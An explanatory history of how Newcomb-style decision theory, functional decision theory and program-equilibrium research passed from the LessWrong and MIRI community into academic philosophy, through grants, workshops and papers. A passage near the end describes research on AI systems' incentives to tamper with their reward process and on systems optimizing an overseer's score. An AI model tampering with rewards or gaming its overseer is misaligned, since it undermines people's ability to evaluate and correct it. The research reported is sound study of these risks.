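# People, funding and institutions that carried decision theory questions into academic AI

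## The decision theory questions and the two communities that met over them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its options are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists work on it. Most of the field concerns ordinary choices, in which an act matters because of what it causes. A smaller part concerns Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision process. Starting around 2012, a small group of researchers, many of them active on internet forums about rationality, brought these problems into university computer science and philosophy departments through workshops, grants, scholarships and new research centers.

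### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Some time earlier a reliable predictor forecast this choice. If she expected the agent to take only the opaque box, she put the million inside; if she expected the agent to take both, she left it empty. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

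| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. The prediction has already been made, and nothing the agent does now can change it. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a follower of CDT takes both. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because the bottom figure in each column of the table is larger.

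Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers ask how likely the million is *given* each choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. One box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, on average, and both boxes are worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. The two theories recommend different choices even when the predictor is much less accurate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) calculated that any accuracy above 50.05% is enough with these sums.

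People who take one box tend to leave rich, which is the main argument against CDT. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also object to EDT by citing the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. On the simplest version of EDT, the agent still gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

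Professional philosophers remain divided on the best-known question in the field, whether to take one box or two. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 39% of those polled in 2020 accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that poll, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows a split of 73% to 21%. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where the newer theories took shape, leaned overwhelmingly toward one box when the forum polled them in 2012.

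### What the newer theories add

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are related proposals in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, rather than a single act. Anyone who runs or accurately models the procedure gets the same output, including the predictor in Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes one box. In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a whole policy. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, which the agent ranks by its prior beliefs.

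Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same calculation. A lesion does no such calculation, so a follower of functional decision theory can take one box and still smoke. They count the money that such an agent collects as evidence for the theory, which critics dispute. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that one-boxers do better even when both boxes are transparent, but treats taking one box there as irrational, since taking both is certain to yield $1,000 more. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a way to realize Newcomb's problem in practice and argues that, in this version, the "why aren't you rich?" argument would count against functional decision theory as much as against CDT. The two sides disagree over whether to judge a theory by how its followers fare or by whether each act was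 the best one available to the agent at the time.

### Two prisoners and two programs

The prisoner's dilemma is the stock example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Two players each choose once, without communicating. Each can either give themselves 1 or give the other player 3, and each cares only about their own total. These payoffs come from Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, with a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on such games. The first number in each cell is yours:

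| | Other player gives you 3 | Other player keeps 1 |
|---|---|---|
| You give 3 (cooperate) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You keep 1 (defect) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting leaves you 1 better off whatever the other player does. Both players follow this reasoning and get 1 each, when each could have had 3.

Lewis saw that the prisoner's dilemma contains a Newcomb's problem for each player. In his version, each prisoner can take a visible $1,000, and declining it gives the other prisoner $1 million. If the two think much alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. A follower of CDT defects even against a perfect psychological twin, because their choice can't affect the twin's. A follower of EDT cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin will cooperate too.

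People mostly have to guess whether they are alike in this way, but two computer programs can be exactly alike, and each can read the other. In a program game, every player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code as input and outputs the player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea and illustrated it with a very short program that cooperates if the opponent's program has the same text as its own and defects otherwise.

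If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation holds even though they play the game only once. Tennenholtz also proved that a more elaborate version, in which the programs punish any player who departs from the agreed text, can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to.

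The weakness is that the test compares the programs character by character. If one programmer types an extra space, a computer would still execute the two programs in the same way, but their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. A comment in the code has the same effect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. So does rewording the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand, which is difficult if they write their programs separately. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", and researchers after Tennenholtz looked for more robust programs that simulate the opponent or search for a proof that it cooperates.

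### The forum and the university around 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI without a university post, started LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with his earlier blog posts. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* describes the site as the main place for discussion of timeless and updateless decision theory in the years that followed. Yudkowsky also co-founded the nonprofit behind much of this work, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His long-term goal, according to Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, was a decision theory for AI systems that keep their preferences stable as they rewrite their own code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) later set out the institute's full case. It argues that neither standard theory describes an ideal procedure for an AI system to approximate, so anyone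 who hopes to align systems smarter than people needs a better one.

Updateless decision theory began on the forum on August 13, 2009, when the contributor Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, and explained that there was little hope of Yudkowsky publishing timeless decision theory soon. A commenter wondered how anyone could make sense of references to unpublished material. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background might rebuild the theory. The institute published the long version, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010.

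People argued about whether that was good enough. Yudkowsky had written that he would not prioritize a full account unless someone would let him do a doctoral thesis on it. *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?*, a later thread, contains a complaint that critics would ask first for an invention, then for a journal article, and then for prominent scholars who supported it. A commenter there thought that any competent philosopher who had read the right books could already reconstruct the theory.

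University researchers worked under different rules. Game theorists and philosophers send their papers to journals or conferences, where other specialists judge them before they appear, and hiring committees count the accepted papers. Professors also train doctoral students, who take their topics to other departments. An idea that exists only in a comment thread gets little recognition in this system, however good it is, because a student cannot safely base a thesis on it.

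Academics had also explored these problems, however. Yudkowsky and Soares name David Gauthier (1994), Christopher Meacham (2010) and Wolfgang Spohn (2012) among those whose ideas resembled their own. The exact-copy program has an even longer academic history. Oesterheld told Filan that the setting first appeared around 1984, that others then reinvented it about three times, and that the early papers all included the same small program.

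### Posts, gifts and bought time

A doctoral place is admission to supervised research that ends in a thesis, commonly after five years or more in the United States and three or four in Britain. A professor has to agree to supervise the student and usually has a strong say in the topic. The student's stipend may come from the university, the professor's grants, teaching work or an outside scholarship. A student who arrives with a scholarship costs the professor little, and so tends to have more freedom to choose the topic.

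A postdoc is a fixed-term research job, often one to three years long, for someone who has finished a doctorate. A senior researcher typically chooses the person and pays them from a grant, so a donor who supports a professor's lab may be supporting young researchers the donor has never heard of.

Funders usually support established scholars through research grants, which require the university to accept a budget, a plan of work and a duty to report. A research gift has fewer conditions. The donor names a lab or professor and a broad purpose, the university often deducts less for overheads, and the professor decides how to spend the money. In a teaching buy-out, the funder pays the university roughly what it costs to have someone else teach a scholar's courses, so the scholar keeps the post and spends the freed months on research. This can be the most useful support an outside funder can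 offer a philosopher, who needs almost no equipment and may teach for much of the year.

Under all of these arrangements, outside funders can pay for research on a topic, but the university still decides whom to admit or hire, and reviewers still decide what to publish.

### What counts as evidence that an idea travelled

An attendance list shows who came to a workshop and when, but not which discussions they joined or whether they kept thinking about the topic afterwards. A grant write-up gives the sum, the recipient and the purpose. Funders usually write it before the work begins, so it is good evidence of what they wanted but not of what the work produced. Acknowledgements in a paper are more informative in this respect because authors write them after the work is done. But authors also thank people out of courtesy, and a reader cannot tell how much each person contributed.

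Occasionally a single paper records where the work was done, who helped and where the idea came from. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) state in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that they developed the project at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They thank Dai, readers of LessWrong and the academic philosopher Kenny Easwaran, among others. They credit a central result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, and they write that philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired the work. One author had partial support from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, so MIRI did not fund everything. The acknowledgements also don't show whether the same people would have found the result without the workshop.

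Shared personnel is much weaker evidence. When a forum writer joins a university lab, the professor may have hired that person because of an existing interest in the subject. The newcomer may work on something unrelated, or may learn more from colleagues in the lab than they learn from the newcomer. Academics had reached program equilibrium, for example, several times without any forum, so a professor and a forum writer who share the idea may both have learned it from Tennenholtz. Showing that an idea passed from one to the other requires more specific evidence, such as a citation to a post or draft, a statement in the paper about where its question came from, or a scholar who began publishing on a new subject after the visit or grant.

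## Paying academic philosophers to work on decision theory

Paying an established scholar to write about an outside idea is the most direct way to get it into the academic literature. The Singularity Institute tried this in 2012, and a London charity's grant fund tried a looser version in 2018 and 2019. But the paper that got furthest into the academic literature was by a philosopher who had attended a workshop and had not been commissioned.

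### A commissioned introduction to timeless decision theory

In 2012 the institute granted the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky's own account was far too long for a journal, so Briggs would have to condense some 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal allows. Supporters of the grant expected this to take many months.

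The institute decided what paper it wanted, approached an academic who could write it, and offered the money in return for an article in one of ten named journals, including *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Review*. Its staff would comment on outlines and drafts. It picked Briggs because it considered Briggs a good explainer with a strong record. *The Philosopher's Annual*, which selects the ten best philosophy papers of each year, had chosen two of Briggs's papers.

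When the institute presented the deal on LessWrong as a model for buying research, readers questioned nearly every part of it. One reader thought philosophers seemed isolated from the mathematicians, computer scientists and economists working on decisions, and asked why the institute had aimed at them. The same reader conceded that only philosophers paid attention to Newcomb's problem, so a paper for another audience would first have to explain why the problem mattered.

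Others worried about relying on one named author and asked what would happen to the money if Briggs decided after a few months that the theory didn't work. The institute replied that anyone who made an argument precise enough to attack had already done at least half of the institute's work. Another reader warned that nobody can promise to get a paper past the referees of a fixed list of journals. Someone else proposed a prize open to every discipline, because a grant to one researcher excludes everyone else. A defender of the grant answered that one very good researcher might produce more than many people writing with no promise of payment. The prize's proposer then suggested spending $10,000 on each method and comparing the results.

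The warning about publication was justified, since no finished version of the paper seems to have appeared. The CV that Briggs had online in early 2016 lists 18 articles and chapters, none of them on timeless decision theory, and does not include the grant. The institute does not seem to have explained publicly what happened or whether it paid the full sum. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced a short paper on the theory by Alex Altair, a former research fellow there. MIRI recommended it as a handy introduction for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians, so this in-house paper served much the same purpose as the one expected from Briggs.

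Briggs later spoke about these questions at a 2017 workshop in Cambridge. The program, published by the conference series DECISION-AI, lists a talk by Briggs on whether Newcomb problems occur in real life. In the abstract, Briggs mentions the newer rivals to CDT and EDT, and argues that cases in which the theories disagree are rare and can often be handled by changing other parts of the problem description. If the grant had any influence on the talk, it did not lead Briggs to agree with the funder.

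### Two teaching buy-outs

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that works on worst-case risks from AI. Its grant fund paid two philosophers for their time without asking for a particular article. The fund's managers give their reasons in *CLR Fund*, CLR's public list of grants.

In November 2018 the fund gave $27,450 to Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The grant freed him from teaching for a year, which the fund's managers expected to double his research hours. His topic was acausal interactions between AI systems, or mutual influence between agents that cannot communicate, as with Lewis's psychological twins. The managers wanted to know whether such interactions are possible for AI systems and what they would imply for the priorities of effective altruists, people who try to use their money and careers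 to do the most good. They thought the subject was neglected because only a handful of people had done scholarly work on it. They recorded no doubts about the grant.

Kokotajlo was already working on decision theory, so the fund was giving him more time for it. At the 2017 workshop where Briggs spoke, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar presented joint work with Kokotajlo. In August 2019 Kokotajlo posted an essay on LessWrong about "commitment races", in which agents rush to commit to a course of action before their rivals can. He later moved into AI forecasting and governance and worked at OpenAI until 2024. The fund may have got the research it wanted, but supporting him did not give it a lasting presence in a philosophy department.

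The second grant went to Arif Ahmed, who was already established in academic philosophy. He was a reader at Cambridge, a post just below professor, and had written *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In October 2019 the fund paid £66,000 ($81,503) to release him from teaching for a year. He planned to do more research on evidential decision theory (EDT) and write another academic book about it.

The managers gave two main reasons. A better understanding of Newcomb-like problems might help researchers find ways for competing AI systems to reach cooperative outcomes. They also thought it was worth showing philosophers where causal reasoning falls short, because non-causal decision theory was not yet established in the discipline and much of the work on it had happened outside universities. A lesser reason was to get practice in making academic grants. The managers remained unsure whether research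 this abstract would ever apply to AI safety.

Ahmed published a short book on EDT with Cambridge University Press in 2021, which fits the plan, although the fund's record does not connect the two. He had defended EDT for years before the grant, so the money could have affected how much he wrote about it but hardly explains why he did. In 2023 he took a post at England's university regulator.

### The 2015 conference at Cambridge

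Ahmed also had an earlier connection with AI safety researchers, which the fund's managers cited. In May 2015 he and the philosopher Huw Price were the lead organizers of a week-long conference at Cambridge, "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". MIRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organized it with the philosophy faculty. CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes its subject as the problems of agents whose confidence in what they are about to do affects their deliberation. According to the mailing-list announcement, *SELF-PREDICTION IN DECISION THEORY AND AI*, MIRI funded the meeting, and two philosophy charities, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, added money for graduate students.

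The program MIRI (2014) posted lists 20 speakers. Three worked at MIRI, whose researchers had mostly published on a forum and on their own website. Most of the others were philosophers, including the prominent decision theorists James Joyce of Michigan and Alan Hájek of the Australian National University. Two were senior computer scientists, Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

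It is less clear how far the audience took up their ideas. MIRI (2015) counted at least six talks that dealt directly with its technical agenda. It listed talks by three MIRI staff members, a research associate at Oxford, a Google engineer who had attended an earlier MIRI workshop, and Russell, whose public lecture on the future of AI coincided with the conference. None was by a philosopher from outside MIRI's circle. Soares later reported that the institute's approach had attracted a lot of interest from the professionals there, but he was not a neutral observer.

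### From a workshop to *The Journal of Philosophy*

Three months after the conference, the philosopher Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, joined Soares and Yudkowsky in Berkeley for the third introductory workshop on logical decision theory, held on August 28–30, 2015, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. Soares and Levinstein later wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), which introduced functional decision theory to the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a philosophy conference held in Seattle that May.

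The paper takes its title from an old puzzle. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You value your life at $1,000, and you can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicts your choices perfectly, and he decided yesterday which city to visit. If he is in the same city as you tomorrow, you die.

CDT runs into trouble because its recommendation changes with the agent's beliefs about what she will do. Suppose she is 90% sure she will stay. Death is then 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000, or $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 minus the $1 fare, or $899. She therefore leans toward fleeing, but this makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, so staying starts to look better. On Joyce's version of the theory, she keeps revising her beliefs until the two options look equally good, when she is 50.05% sure of staying. She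 may then do either, even though fleeing means paying $1 and dying in Aleppo instead.

A follower of functional decision theory reasons that Death predicted her choice by working through the same decision procedure she is using now. Death will be wherever the procedure sends her, so she stays and keeps the dollar. EDT gives the same answer, so the paper uses a different case to argue against it. A predictor known for honesty has found out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or the house is infested and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends it. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and both CDT and functional decision theory recommend refusing.

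The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also draws on the specialists who had met at Cambridge. It mainly criticizes Joyce's treatment of unstable problems, and one of its arguments against CDT is a counterexample by Ahmed. Its own theory has a large gap. The theory relies on working out what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different output, but a fixed mathematical function has only one output for a given input. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2017), compared this to asking how the world would look if a number other than 3 were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Nobody had a satisfactory account of such reasoning, or of when two algorithms count as similar, and the manuscript left both problems to later work.

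MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the discipline, had accepted a revised version of the paper. It came out in May 2020 as Levinstein and Soares (2020), with the academic's name first. Its publication is better evidence than any of the three grants that the idea reached academic philosophy. MIRI's announcement describes functional decision theory as a successor to Yudkowsky's theory and a generalization of Wei Dai's, so the idea can be traced from forum posts in 2009 to the journal in 2020. The workshop's role is less certain, because the discussion that MIRI linked to that weekend concerned proof lengths and logical counterfactuals, and Levinstein may have met the theory elsewhere.

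### What philosophers objected to

A longer paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares fared worse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed it for a philosophy journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the paper had already been through one, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz denied that working outside academia had counted against Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought that they made a significant point but wrote unclearly, placed their work badly in the existing literature and claimed more than they had shown. A doctorate in philosophy trains people to avoid these faults. The two papers differ too much for a strict comparison, but the accepted one had a trained philosopher as co-author, which at least suggests that the training helped.

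Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. In his example, having children would make you miserable, and your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not have had you. You prefer a miserable life to none, so the theory recommends having children, and you end up worse off than a follower of CDT. His technical objection was to the gap that Levinstein and Soares had acknowledged. In ordinary mathematics a false premise implies everything, so if you suppose that a function gives an output it does not give, you can conclude both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

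William MacAskill, another critic, came from inside the effective altruism movement. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) at the prompting of the AI researcher Carl Shulman, who wanted a quick way to understand why academic decision theorists and the rationality community disagreed. MacAskill objected that the theory sometimes requires an agent to take the worse of two certain outcomes because of that choice's effects in situations that never arose. He also doubted that there is any exact fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

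Defenders answered the first objection by describing a bet. A good predictor offers you a fair coin toss in which you win $2 or lose $1, but she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid up after losing. An agent who never accepts a certain loss would refuse to pay after losing and so never wins anything, while an agent who would pay makes 50 cents per toss on average. They replied to Schwarz's examples that the agents they defend rarely end up in the bad situations, since a blackmailer who expects a refusal has little reason to send a letter. Schwarz accepted that such agents may often do better on average across a population, but argued that once the letter has arrived, the agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

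Part of the disagreement is over what a decision theory is for. In a 2017 talk on joint work with Kokotajlo, Kumar distinguished the norms of rational choice from the decision procedures to install in AI systems, and argued that neither CDT nor EDT is a good procedure to install. That is a substantial concession to the philosophers, because a procedure can be sensible to build into a machine without being a correct account of rationality. But it does not settle the engineering question in the newer theory's favor. Schwarz said that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it doesn't want the twin to suffer.

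### How far the work reached AI researchers

The 2017 workshop began a series meant to bring decision theorists and AI researchers together. Price organized it with Yang Liu, also of Cambridge, and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich. According to DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, meetings followed in Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019, and the pandemic prevented a fourth planned for Beijing.

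Some AI researchers did come to the first meeting. Halpern spoke about agents that lose utility when they compute, and Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind spoke about a related approach to limited computing power. Neither abstract mentions Newcomb's problem. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn discussed reasons why decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI. By the following year the series had moved further from MIRI's questions. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists the Munich meeting's themes as quantum information theory, social networks and causal inference, and names nobody from MIRI among the invited speakers.

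The funding also came from different sources. In *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, their introduction to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) thank a partnership between the two universities, the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. They do not mention MIRI or CLR. The university partnership also funded a follow-on project, which ran from 2020 to 2024 according to LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The general subject of decision theory and AI therefore had ordinary academic support, though not necessarily the forum's version of it.

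Two of the seven papers in the special issue are directly about Newcomb-like problems. Kenny Easwaran, who had attended a MIRI workshop in 2013 and spoken at the 2015 conference, classified the problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links the agent's act to the state of the world. Caspar Oesterheld studied an AI system that tries to earn the highest score from an overseer. The system uses a decision theory to choose its actions, and the overseer uses one to judge how good each action was. Oesterheld worked out in which situations each theory describes the system's behavior. A designer who chooses only the system's decision theory may therefore get behavior that follows the overseer's.

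A third paper, by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, is the closest to mainstream AI research. It analyzes when a system trained by rewards has an incentive to tamper with the reward process, and uses causal diagrams to find designs that remove the incentive. Kumar and Krakovna had both been to MIRI workshops, but the paper's question does not depend on predictors or copies, so their attendance is weak evidence of where the question came from.

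Most of this work ended up in philosophy. *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Synthese* are philosophy journals, Levinstein and Easwaran are philosophers, and the AI researchers who took part mostly brought topics they already worked on. Oesterheld is the main exception, since he was then doing a doctorate in computer science, but he had come to the questions through the AI safety community, not through the commissioned paper or the buy-outs.

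## MIRI's research workshops, 2013 to 2018

MIRI commissioned work from outsiders and also invited them to do research alongside its own staff. Levinstein's visit in August 2015 was part of a series that began in November 2012, when Yudkowsky and three guests spent a week in Berkeley on problems of logic and self-reference. Mathematical topics suited MIRI's hope of reaching universities. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), notes from a meeting with a large grantmaker, MIRI found that technical research gave it much more traction with academics than strategy research did.

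### Who came, and what they worked on

MIRI published the names and affiliations of the people at most of its workshops. The table covers the long workshops of 2013 and 2014, the later ones on decision theory, and a weekend for interns in 2018. They took place in Berkeley unless marked otherwise.

| Dates | People | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 3–24, 2013 | 12 | Self-reference; cooperation between programs |
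| July 8–14, 2013 | 8 | Self-modifying systems; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| September 7–13, 2013 | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 23–29, 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves |
| December 14–20, 2013 | 13 | Self-modifying systems; logic and probability |
| May 3–11, 2014 | 9 | Decision theory; agents that build successors |
| May 4–6, 2015 | 9 | Introduction to logical decision theory |
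| June 12–14, 2015 | 11 | Introduction to logical decision theory |
| August 28–30, 2015 | 11 | Introduction to logical decision theory |
| August 12–14, 2016 | 9 | Decision theory |
| July 20–22, 2018 | 13 | Open problems in AI safety, for interns |

The six workshops of 2013 and 2014 had 35 different participants. Twenty-five were listed at least once with a university affiliation, and their universities included Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Another five worked at Google. Some participants were established scholars, such as the mathematical physicist John Baez of UC Riverside, but several of the most active were graduate students.

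Only the September 2013 workshop was wholly about decision theory. Much of the work at the other workshops concerned what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. An AI system that acts only when it can prove the action is safe meets this obstacle when it considers building a successor that reasons from the same axioms. To approve the successor, it would have to prove that whatever those axioms imply is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this. The same theorem also helps programs cooperate.

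One version of MIRI's workshop page repeats the July 2013 names under April 2013 and the November 2017 names under April 2017, so both April lists need a second source. The first mistake is serious because the July list omits three people who co-wrote the paper that came out of the April workshop. A fuller version of the page lists 12 names for April 2013. They match MIRI's announcement (2013) that the four people from the first workshop would return with eight newcomers, and that only the original four would stay after April 11. For April 2017 the fuller version lists 17 people, of whom only Jessica Taylor also appears under November.

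The listed affiliations may also be unreliable. When MIRI (2014) announced the May 2014 workshop, it listed the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire at the University of Wisconsin, but the attendance page lists him at Quixey, a software company, from September 2013.

In 2015 MIRI switched to three-day introductory workshops for people new to its research. Three of the six workshops were on logical decision theory, a name for the family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. The same four MIRI researchers hosted all three, which drew 19 visitors, 14 of them from universities. Each visitor attended only one of the three, so the format reached more people than the long workshops but gave them much less time to work together.

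MIRI then looked for a wider academic audience. From May 27 to June 17, 2016, it hosted talks and workshops in Berkeley with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* describes the program as an effort to start conversations between people with different approaches. Stefano Ermon of Stanford spoke about probabilistic inference, and MIRI also listed work by Stuart Russell and LaVictoire on keeping AI systems open to correction. Four workshops of 14 to 20 participants each covered transparency, robustness, the specification of preferences, and agents that must take one another into account. Only the last, which lasted one day, was close to decision theory. MIRI named the institutions that took part but not the people, so its lists don't show whether any participants went on to study decision theory.

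Two months later MIRI held another workshop on decision theory itself. All nine participants had attended earlier workshops. Seven worked at MIRI, and the other two were at Berkeley. Four further workshops in 2016 and 2017 were for people with a background in machine learning. By then MIRI was discussing decision theory mostly in-house, and its events for outsiders covered other topics.

Interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley met over a weekend in July 2018 to discuss conceptual foundations and open problems in AI safety. Seven participants came from MIRI, five came from CHAI, and one had no affiliation. Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, who both attended, later became well known in the field, though not for work on Newcomb-like problems.

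### From forum posts to "Robust Cooperation"

The April 2013 workshop produced the series' best-known decision theory result, a program that cooperates with others like it even when their code differs. Tennenholtz's earlier program cooperates only with an exact textual copy of itself, which left cooperation between programs with different code as an open problem.

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) draws on interviews with many of the contributors and traces the work back to LessWrong. In December 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of updateless decision theory that he had developed with Vladimir Nesov, a graduate student in Moscow. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, applied it to a proof of cooperation. These posts inspired LaVictoire, then a postdoc at Wisconsin, to attempt the same for timeless decision theory.

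LaVictoire got little reaction online. On a trip to California in July 2012, he sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, and they encouraged him to continue. In August, Slepnev told him that his program, Masquerade, had a fatal flaw. LaVictoire repaired it the following month and began a draft. He also proposed a test for whether such a program was the best possible, and in October he noticed that Masquerade failed it.

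The workshop started with a partly written paper. LaVictoire gave the others a tutorial, and as they adjusted Masquerade they arrived at a general class of programs, which they named modal agents. These programs choose their moves based only on what they can prove about the opponent's behavior. Two Google engineers, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software that works out what any two modal agents would do against each other. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano devised PrudentBot, the program the paper recommends.

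LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June 2013, and later workshops served as a kind of peer review. In September, Kenny Easwaran found that one minor claim was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff's attempted repair grew so long that LaVictoire cut the claim. In December, Benya Fallenstein found and fixed a gap elsewhere in the draft. The full paper came out in January 2014, nine months after the workshop.

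A shorter version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and four colleagues, appeared at a workshop at that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a major academic meeting. LaVictoire gave his affiliation as Quixey, Bárász as a Swiss company called Nilcons, and Herreshoff as Google. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky gave theirs as MIRI. Christiano, in Berkeley's computer science department, was the only one of the six with a university address.

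### How two FairBots come to cooperate

FairBot, the paper's simplest new kind of player, receives the opponent's source code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If both players instead ran each other's code to see what happens, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

FairBot looks for its proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express a claim such as "this program cooperates with that one". As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate back, so no opponent can exploit it.

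When one FairBot meets another, both cooperate. Slepnev had already proved this using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is harder to see from the rule alone, because each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection seems to fit that rule as well as mutual cooperation does.

The notation □P means "Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic can prove □P → P, meaning "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove □P → P for every statement.

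Suppose two people each write a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". LaVictoire and colleagues argue as follows.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both statements from the two programs' code.
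2. Together these imply that if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. So Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not their text, so extra spaces and comments make no difference. The programs can even use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to support this reasoning.

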